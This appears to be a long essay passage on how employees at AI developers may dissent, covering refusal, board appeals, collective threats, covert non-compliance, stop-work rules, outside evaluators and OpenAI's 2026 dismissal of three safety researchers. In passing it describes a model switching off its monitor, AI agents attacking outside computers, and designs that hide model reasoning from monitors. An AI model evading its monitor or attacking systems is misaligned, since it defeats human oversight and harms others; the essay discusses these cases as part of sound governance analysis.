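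A useful test for each sentence is whether someone without the job could have asserted it. Anyone can say that AI might kill everyone and estimate the probability. A safety lead who does so speaks as a private person with an unusually good background, and her company should leave her alone. But only an insider can report that the company has no plan, or that senior staff are more worried than junior staff. Those are claims about the organisation, and a disclaimer does not turn them into opinions. Before posting one, she should check that it is accurate and that the company has either made it public or would not reasonably treat it as confidential. Hubinger could probably meet that standard, because developers, including his own employer, had said openly that the problem remained unsolved.

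A company that dislikes a critical post by a current or former employee can publish its own position. The Supreme Court made much the same point to the school board in *Pickering*, and an AI developer can reach readers more easily than a school board could in the 1960s. The company has a better reason to object when a safety lead publicly vouches for a product. If she posts that a new model is safe and adds "views my own", customers may still rely on her title and access, and neither she nor the company should be able to disown the assurance later.

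## Refusing, bypassing and blocking a company decision

An employee who posts her opinion leaves the decision with the company. An engineer takes very little of it away by declining to sign, more by joining half her team in threatening to leave, and all of it by shutting down the launch herself. The more authority she takes, the better her evidence needs to be, and the more it matters that someone else can check it.

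### Refusing to take part

In 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud business refused to build an "air gap", a way of physically isolating sensitive data that Google needed to compete for secret military work. Bloomberg reported that their managers then postponed the feature. The engineers didn't sabotage anything, and Google could still have given the job to others.

Conscientious refusal of this sort is the easiest form of dissent to justify. A contract that obliges someone to work can hardly oblige her to take part in what she believes is a serious wrong, and her refusal leaves everyone else free to decide for themselves. Refusal is also more credible than an objection in a meeting, which a manager may discount because it carries little risk. A specialist who risks her job by refusing to sign evidently means what she says.

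One objection to refusing is that someone less careful may do the work instead. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the problem with George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job researching it. If George declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams denied that this settles the matter, because George is responsible for his own projects in a way that he is not responsible for the other man's. The objection has more force in safety work, because if the most careful engineers refuse to work on the riskiest releases, those releases will get the least careful reviews. An engineer who refuses can reduce this danger by putting her reasons in writing, so that whoever is asked to sign off next has to answer them.

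The law mainly protects people who refuse work that is illegal or dangerous to workers. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance men at an Ohio factory refused to walk on a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal regulation that protects such a refusal if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no time to call in an inspector, and has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the danger.

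Section 6311 of California's Labor Code covers refusals of work that would break a safety standard and create "a real and apparent hazard to the employee or their fellow employees". The California Legislature's *AB-1371 Occupational safety and health* (2025) proposes a replacement that would also cover any task that a worker reasonably feared would injure her or a colleague, if the employer had not given a reassuring answer. She would receive full pay until the danger had passed or the company gave her a safe task. Even this wider right would not help the engineer whose model switched off its monitor, because the people the model might hurt are mostly outside the company.

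An engineer who refuses to do illegal work has a better claim, since section 1102.5 covers refusals as well as reports. But it gives her less room for error when she refuses than when she reports. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that a person who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law, not just that she had reasonable cause to think so. She could probably show that if her manager told her to approve a false public statement about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids such statements. She could not show it if she refused to work on a release that was reckless but lawful.

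*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) shows how little protection conscience alone gives an employee. Grace Pierce, a doctor, worked on a liquid diarrhoea medicine intended for infants and elderly people, among others. It contained a large amount of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She refused to continue, resigned after the company told her she was being demoted, and sued. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code of ethics can sometimes protect a refusal, but it found nothing in hers that clearly forbade the research. It also stressed that the company could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration agreed. The court did not think one doctor's personal morals should decide whether a project goes ahead.

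A safety engineer who refuses to work on a model still in testing would probably lose in court for similar reasons. The analogy is weaker once the company is about to release the model. The New Jersey judges could rely on a regulator to catch the danger if Pierce was right, but no American agency has to approve a new AI model before the public gets it.

### Going over a manager's head

An employee who bypasses a manager takes the concern to someone with more authority. The case for doing so is that directors answer for the whole company and cannot act on a danger they don't know about. NASA's senior officials approved the Challenger launch without knowing that the contractor's engineers had advised against it. An engineer who writes to the board leaves the decision to the directors, who may well agree with her manager.

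One argument against bypassing management is that a board sent every lost argument will soon stop reading them. A bypass also tends to give the board only one side. In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying. Sutskever was a director himself, so he was entitled to write to them. But much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who reported to Altman. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned, and that he had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the problem disappear.

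The directors removed Altman that November. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) notes that Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the decision. Sutskever may have been right about Altman, and he had some reason to fear warning him. But directors who act on a file the accused has never seen will find their decision hard to defend, as OpenAI's did within days. An engineer who writes to the board should say what she saw herself and what she heard from others, and she should normally suggest that the directors ask her manager for his account.

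Companies care about how employees handle and pass on information, as well as what it contains. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's statement that the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The three believe the real reason was their advocacy for safety. A company that wants to hear bad news can avoid many such disputes by authorising a route for employees to report concerns to the board, as SB 53 already requires of the largest developers.

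### Open disobedience and Rawls's conditions

Philosophers usually discuss open disobedience in terms that John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Civil disobedience, in his account, is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change the law or government policy. Conscientious refusal is non-compliance with a direct order, and the person who refuses need not be trying to persuade anyone. Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified if three conditions held:

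1. The protesters object to a substantial and clear injustice.
2. They have made ordinary political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
3. If everyone with an equally good case protested in the same way, the result would not be serious disorder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* explains that the protesters must also be willing to accept the legal consequences, which shows their fidelity to the rule of law.

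An employee who disobeys her manager usually breaks no law, so these conditions apply to her only by analogy. The second one transfers well, since she should use the company's own channels first if there is time. The requirement of a clear injustice is met when a company hides a failed test from its customers, but not when it openly accepts a 2% risk. Accepting that risk may be a terrible mistake, but honest people can disagree about it. The condition about disorder is a useful warning against letting each team halt whatever alarms it.

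In other respects, the theory fits companies poorly. Rawls designed it for a "nearly just society" with a legitimate democratic government. Citizens ought to put up with some bad laws because they had an equal say in making them and everyone is sometimes outvoted. An engineer has no vote on her company's board. The company's claim to her obedience rests on her promise, her salary and its ownership of the systems she works on. This claim is weaker than a democracy's, so she needs less reason to disobey an instruction than a citizen needs to break a law.

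An employee can leave a company much more easily than a citizen can leave a country. If she objects mainly to being the sort of person who works there, she should probably resign rather than stay and resist. But resigning ends only her own involvement. The people the model might hurt never joined the company and cannot escape the danger by resigning. If she objects on their behalf, telling her she can leave is a poor reply, though it does not follow that she may act in their name.

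Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (2012) disputes the common view that someone who quietly refuses to take part in what she objects to has a stronger claim to a moral right or legal defence than someone who breaks a rule to change it. Her *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023), which concerns climate activists, gives part of the reason: people who commit civil disobedience are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of their convictions. By this standard, an engineer who openly refuses and asks the company to change its policy deserves at least as much respect as one who discreetly moves to another project. Managers will generally prefer the discreet engineer, who causes less trouble but also tells them less about her objections. However, Brownlee's standard is hard on people who can't safely take the risk. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may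 have equally deep convictions but hide her refusal out of fear.

Many employees who object to a release have no part in it and therefore nothing to refuse. Citizens face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that activists cannot directly disobey police brutality, so they break some other law in protest. An engineer on an unrelated team could, for example, neglect her own work in protest, but her colleagues would have trouble seeing the connection, so she would do better to sign a letter.

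In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas goes further than Brownlee and defends some disobedience that is covert or otherwise "uncivil", such as helping people escape from slavery. She argues that the principles philosophers use to support a duty to obey the law, including fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, can also require people to resist it. The duty of rescue fits AI best, because an engineer who knows about a failed monitor may be among the few people able to prevent an accident. But a safety engineer is usually relying on a forecast, unlike the people who hid escaped slaves, and her colleagues can test it only if she tells them about it. Delmas's argument therefore supports a dissenter who hides her name to avoid punishment much better than one who hides her evidence.

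### Threatening to leave together

Staff are as free to leave as the company is to dismiss them. One resignation seldom changes a company's plans, but hundreds could, so a joint threat to leave takes more authority from managers than a refusal does. Staff have used collective pressure, with or without threats, for quite different ends.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. They asked the chief executive to cancel Google's work on it and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The signatories won even though they made up less than 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company. But the programme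 continued with other contractors, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

OpenAI's staff were far more united when they reversed the board's removal of Altman. The directors dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

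Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a choice between slow, cautious development and a conventional start-up, and concludes that the vast majority of employees preferred the start-up. Some may simply have thought the board had treated Altman unfairly, since it explained so little. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. OpenAI had set up the board to put its mission ahead of profit, and the staff defeated it in under a week. Relying on employees to restrain an AI developer therefore carries a risk, because they can also remove existing restraints.

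The third case is a private political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that spends money to support pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. In May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group, according to an employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI announced in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for the company and that employees were free to donate personally.

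Ten days later, Brockman told staff on the company's Slack that he had no plans to donate more. He said he regretted that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In July some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group. That group later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal, while Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits the staff.

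Brockman's message is good evidence that employees' unhappiness mattered to him, but weaker evidence that it forced his decision. Stan reports that the group had expected the second payment in the first quarter of the year, so it was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman also said only that he had no plans "at this time". The group had received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could manage without him.

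The staff were pressuring a colleague over how he spent his own money in politics, though they claim the same freedom for themselves when they post about AI policy. This would be troubling if he were a junior engineer, but he was the company's president, and people reasonably read a president's politics as a guide to the company's. Transformer found that the head of an affiliated group had described OpenAI itself as one of his funders, though OpenAI denied giving any money. It seems fair to ask the president to keep his politics from being mistaken for the company's, but it would be unfair to demand that he support a particular candidate.

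#### Who gave employees this power

Nobody elected or appointed these employees to make such decisions, whereas the Pentagon answers to an elected government and OpenAI's directors had legal authority over its chief executive. The employees had power because they were hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Employees may lose that power if AI systems take over much of the research.

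Still, a joint threat to resign has advantages over a lone act of resistance. Many people have to agree before it works, which screens out most individual errors, and the company can always decide to let them go. It is also one of the few checks on a developer that do not depend on a regulator. Its main weakness is that employees who are hard to replace have leverage whether or not they are right. Researchers who build the most profitable models have more leverage than those who test them. People may also sign a letter because everyone around them has signed, and surely not all of the 700 people who signed at OpenAI had made their own judgement about corporate governance.

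Letters that make no threat constrain management much less. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Altman did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* but said he agreed with many of its principles. The letter did not oblige him to do anything more.

Officials in Washington complain that staff pressure makes AI companies unpredictable. Curi reports that policymakers see the companies as inconsistent because they oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint has some basis. Transformer reports that in 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, the company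 dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one. A legislator who had relied on OpenAI's original position would have been right to feel annoyed.

But employees are only one cause. Curi's sources say that executives have also adapted to public hostility and to the year's safety incidents. Later in October, officials complained to Axios that executives themselves swing between promising prosperity and predicting catastrophe, according to a summary by the Russian news site Vesti.ru. Consistency is also less valuable when the position is bad. Companies could reduce the burden on legislators by letting staff argue about a bill before announcing a position on it.

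### Obeying in public and resisting in secret

An employee can also agree to a decision and then not carry it out. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, uses the term "guerrilla government" for career officials working against their superiors' wishes, often without telling them. *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) describes officials who carry out orders slowly, leak documents, or write letters for campaigners to send to the officials' own bosses. In one of her cases, federal wildlife staff in Nevada worked quietly with environmental groups to get water for wetlands where fish and birds were dying. In 1990, Congress passed a law that helped supply the water.

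O'Leary treats guerrillas as neither heroes nor villains. She suggests that officials ask themselves whether they are right about the facts, whether the damage would be immediate and permanent, and whether acting more openly would work. Her cases are weak evidence about how often guerrillas do good, because people whose secret resistance ended badly are presumably less willing to discuss it with her.

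Secrecy has a practical advantage because a person who refuses openly loses her post to someone more obedient, while a guerrilla remains in position to prevent harm. Rawls called covert non-compliance on principle "conscientious evasion", and his example was breaking laws that required people to return escaped slaves. Few people now think those who broke these laws should have told the authorities.

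The Nevada officials could also say that the public, through its laws, had given them the job of protecting wildlife. An engineer at a private company has no such mandate, and her secrecy can create a new danger. Suppose her manager tells her to make the monitor less sensitive because it raises too many false alarms. She thinks this is reckless, so she leaves the setting alone but says she changed it. A colleague who studies the next month's alarms will misread them because he thinks the setting has changed. If alarms stay frequent, he may conclude that the model has become more dangerous, or that the monitor is broken and the company should remove it.

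Safety work depends on honest reports more than most work does. An engineer who tells her manager she needs two more weeks for a sound test is using her professional judgement, even if she hopes the delay will change his mind. But if the test has finished and she says it is still running, she is lying to the person who has to make the decision. Secret non-compliance therefore seems harder to justify at an AI developer than open refusal, even though it often looks like a smaller step.

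### Blocking the release

An override is easiest to justify in an emergency. Suppose an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, and the engineer on duty can disconnect it but doesn't have permission. Nobody with authority answers the phone. She should disconnect it, because the harm is happening now, the company can reconnect the agent later, and she can report what she did within minutes.

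An employee who revokes the credentials for a launch that her manager has considered and approved may not know about safeguards that other teams have built, and she leaves nobody able to correct her. She may also be committing a crime. Michael Thomas, who ran computer systems at a Texas software company, deleted files and disabled backups before quitting. He argued that his job had authorised him to delete files. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, because permission to use a system does not include permission to damage it. The federal statute counts making a system unavailable as damage. Thomas was not protesting about safety, but the statute has no exception for safety protests.

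An employee's good intentions do not remove the problem either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why a well-meaning group will act too often if any one member can act alone. It compares this to an auction where, as *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) puts it, the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The same reasoning applies when any one member can spoil a group's project.

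Suppose that a release is in fact safe enough to go ahead, that *n* employees could each block it, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to do so. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody errs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person blocks the release is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 20 people can each block a release that the company should make, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 50 people, it is 92%. If at least two of the 20 had to agree to block the release, the chance would fall to 26%.

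Real errors are correlated. If all 20 people read the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance that at least one of them errs is therefore lower than the formula gives, since it assumes independent errors, but a second opinion also helps less.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three remedies. People can share their evidence, allow for the likelihood that they are the outlier, or leave the decision to a group or institution even if they still disagree with it. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* develops the second remedy. A rational person asks why nobody else has acted and becomes more cautious. In the post's example, 15 people can each publish a risky paper, and each person's impression of it is 75% accurate. Someone with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. The post adds that majority voting would reduce mistakes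 much faster.

The curse does not apply equally to every form of dissent, because it requires that one person can bring about the result.

| Act | Can one person bring about the result? | Does the curse count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sign | Only if nobody else can sign | Rarely |
| Writing to the board | No, the directors decide | No, since it shares evidence with them |
| Threatening to leave together | No, unless one of them is irreplaceable | Very little, if people judge for themselves |
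| Secret non-compliance | Often | Yes, and others may never find the error |
| Publishing confidential facts | Yes | Yes, because nobody can withdraw them |
| Override | Yes | Yes, most strongly if nobody can undo it |

Critics reply that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good in history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists several, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back, so a further principle of caution would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse may have done good overall if other pressures had made people too timid. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with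 access to them presumably thought that nobody should.

Those pressures are strong at an AI developer, where staff own equity and can lose their jobs at any time. Quite possibly, too few of them speak up. That is a reason to make raising an alarm safer, but it doesn't justify letting any one employee cancel a release.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to companies. If five developers could each publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, the most optimistic of them would effectively decide for everyone. People who cite the curse against an engineer acting alone should also be ready to accept it as an argument for common rules on release.

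### Authority to stop work

Some hazardous industries authorize every worker to stop work in an emergency, which would otherwise mean overriding a company decision. A 2013 American rule requires offshore oil and gas operators to let anyone on a platform stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Colleagues must comply at once. The operator must also name the person with ultimate authority over the work, and only that person can decide that the danger is over and work may resume.

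The rule separates the power to start a pause from the power to end it. An oil rig worker who smells gas can stop the job without permission, but she cannot close the platform because she disapproves of oil. This prevents most of the harm that could come from letting any one employee stop work. Someone will still stop it by mistake fairly often, but the delay will last only hours. A pause is worth taking when the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the cost of waiting. If a day's delay cost an AI developer $20 million and the accident would do $1 billion of damage, a day's pause that prevented it would be worth taking if the probability of the accident were above 2%.

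People who have the authority to stop work may not use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority under company policy when the rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 of them. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have alarmed them, and nobody stopped the job. A right to stop work helps only if people recognise the danger and believe the company will not hold a false alarm against them.

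AI developers could adopt the arrangement most easily for systems that are already running. Any engineer who saw an agent attack an outside computer could suspend the agent, and a named person who was not responsible for the project's deadline would decide when to restart it. The arrangement suits releases less well, because the danger may be months away and the engineer has time to persuade someone. For releases, a company could instead require a safety lead's signature and say in advance who may overrule her. Anyone who wanted to release the model without her signature would have to overrule her by name.

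## Talking to outside safety evaluators

A manager who can overrule a safety lead has more reason to be careful if someone outside the company will examine the decision. AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators access. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, does not work for the developers it examines, and it may publish findings that embarrass them. Yet its staff may use a developer's laptops, work in its offices and question its engineers.

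Evaluators need to talk to employees because records are hard to interpret without help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. An engineer who knows the system might point an evaluator to the right log in a minute.

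When an employee talks to an outside safety evaluator, the company wants her to be frank and also to keep its secrets. She can't safely assume that everything internal is off limits, as she can with a journalist, or that she can discuss nearly everything, as she can with a teammate. What she may say depends on an agreement between the company and the evaluator's organisation, which she may never have read.

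### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

The fullest public account of OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a dispute over whether future models should keep writing out their reasoning for people to check. In the summer of 2026, staff at several developers discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer and write less of it down.

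Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

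Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says they communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of the inquiry caused friction. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

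On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff called in several people, including the three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators thought that Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read his Signal exchanges with the three. They found that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

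About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Each of the three describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.
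- Balesni says that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and told nobody else what it said.

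All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox in itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a later reference to a "pattern of misconduct", also without details.

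In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations.

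By early December, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled, which rule each broke, or whether it had warned them before. It is also not known whether colleagues who used Signal the same way kept their jobs. None of the three is publicly known to have sued.

### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI had some reason to investigate. Someone had apparently told reporters about the design of its most valuable model, and two of the three researchers it dismissed were in regular contact with the man it suspected. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. Dismissing three respected safety researchers at once during a national argument about AI safety was bound to look terrible, and OpenAI could have found a quieter way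 if it had only wanted to silence them.

On the other hand, all three had campaigned on subjects awkward for the company, and its explanations have been vague. The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either account, because an investigator cannot infer what a missing message said. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", which is fair, since they limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone. But they also destroy the record that could have cleared him.

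A third possibility, which Balesni himself has raised, is that tired and frightened people ran the investigation badly. OpenAI might sincerely but wrongly believe that the three betrayed it. It could have reduced that risk by giving each of them a written account of what it thought they had disclosed, and to whom. This would have revealed few new secrets, because they had already seen whatever information they allegedly mishandled. The company's lawyers may have worried that a written account would be used in a lawsuit, but that is not a security reason for withholding one.

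The search of the phones was probably lawful, at least in part. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages, except those they reasonably believe to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Chats with the suspected leaker seem to fit that exception. It would not justify reading everything else on the phones, and nobody has said publicly how far the search went.

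If any of the three sued, their best claim might rest on concerns raised inside OpenAI rather than on anything involving METR. Balesni says that he took his worry about opaque designs to a director and an executive. SB 53 protects such a warning if he reasonably believed that OpenAI's work posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. His claim is weakest on whether the danger was specific, because his proposal was about designs the whole industry should avoid. Even if he met that requirement, OpenAI could try to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, and its sincere belief that he had leaked might be enough, even if mistaken. He could also cite OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which promises to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith. Under the reasoning in *Guz*, a written promise like this can sometimes bind an employer.

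### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had previously dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Until April 2024, he worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. He described his dismissal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

By his account, he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or methods. After a serious security incident, he sent it to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. The alleged leak concerned another document, a set of ideas about the precautions developers would need as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent this document to three outside researchers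 for feedback, which he said was normal at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He says the company also told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

OpenAI denied this, saying that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure. It also said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. He said the company had also accused him of not being forthcoming during its inquiry.

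Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say that they removed the secrets from a safety document before showing it to outsiders, and in each case OpenAI evidently thought that the employee had disclosed too much. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner learned which document and which line the company objected to. Outsiders can therefore judge the accusation, and the line, which gave a rough date for AGI, does not look like much of a secret. Mowshowitz thinks this specificity made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the later case. If so, the company learned the wrong lesson, because a vague accusation frightens the remaining staff more when they cannot tell what to avoid.

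Two disputed dismissals in two and a half years, at a company with thousands of employees, are not strong evidence of the pattern critics see. They do show that letting each researcher decide what counts as sensitive is a poor system, even when the researcher is careful.

### Job, content, channel and recipient

Korbak's best argument is that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR, and it would be unfair to punish someone for doing an assigned task. But the assignment did not cover everything he might have said. The argument is also weaker legally, because at-will employment lets a company dismiss someone for doing work it ordered. California's whistleblower law protects reports even when making them is part of the employee's job, but only if they go to someone on the statute's list.

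The content is harder to judge than it seems, because a document can reveal a secret without stating it. A proposal for companies to promise never to build a certain kind of model may lead a clever reader to suspect that one of them is building it. Balesni may have removed every technical detail from his proposal and still have told Greenblatt something that OpenAI wanted to keep quiet. If the company had already approved the conversation, that would be a misjudgement but hardly a betrayal.

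A rule about which channels employees may use protects the company against interception and ensures that there is a record. Breaking it matters much less when the company has cleared the content. If Korbak used Signal to arrange a meeting, a reminder would have been enough. If he used it to describe an unreleased model, the disclosure would have been a serious breach, and using Signal would have made it worse.

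No American statute clearly protects an employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator. SB 53 covers reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, and an evaluator such as METR is neither. OpenAI's website tells staff that they may report to government agencies, but METR is not one. In Britain, by contrast, section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorised as having reported to the employer. The EU directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel, and its preamble mentions auditors as a possibility. A developer in London or Paris could therefore make its evaluator a protected recipient by naming it in its own reporting procedures.

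The table shows how the answer changes for the engineer whose model switched off its monitor. In the first three rows, the company has made her its contact for an evaluator. In the last two, she works on something else.

| What she does | Part of her job? | Content cleared? | Channel approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the failed test on the company's chat system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Official-duty speech, which the company asked for |
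| Explains it on Signal | Yes | Yes | No | A minor breach, unless she had ignored a warning |
| Describes a secret model design on the company's chat system | Not this topic | No | Yes | A breach of confidentiality, serious if she meant to do it |
| Tells the evaluator about the test after her manager refuses to | No | No | No | A bypass, which may be morally justified but has no clear legal protection in America |
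| Sends the evaluator her essay on published incidents | No | Nothing secret in it | None needed | Private speech |

In the fourth row, she could protect herself somewhat by also sending the facts to the state's Attorney General or to a director, since that report could be a protected disclosure even though the conversation with the evaluator is not. The company could still say it dismissed her for the conversation, so she would be safer making the protected report first and letting the official or director decide whether the evaluator should know. The Attorney General might be more receptive than a year ago, since California sued OpenAI in November over what the state called a loss of control of the company's agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

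### The access agreements of autumn 2026

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

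UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Hindustan Times adds that the company excludes some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An engineer can therefore assume that sharing is allowed unless the information falls into an excluded category. Unfortunately, architecture is also the subject that worried Balesni, since a model's design determines how much of its reasoning people can read.

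The first results were more restricted than the announcement implied. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. The list is very useful because it tells readers what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for much of the rest.

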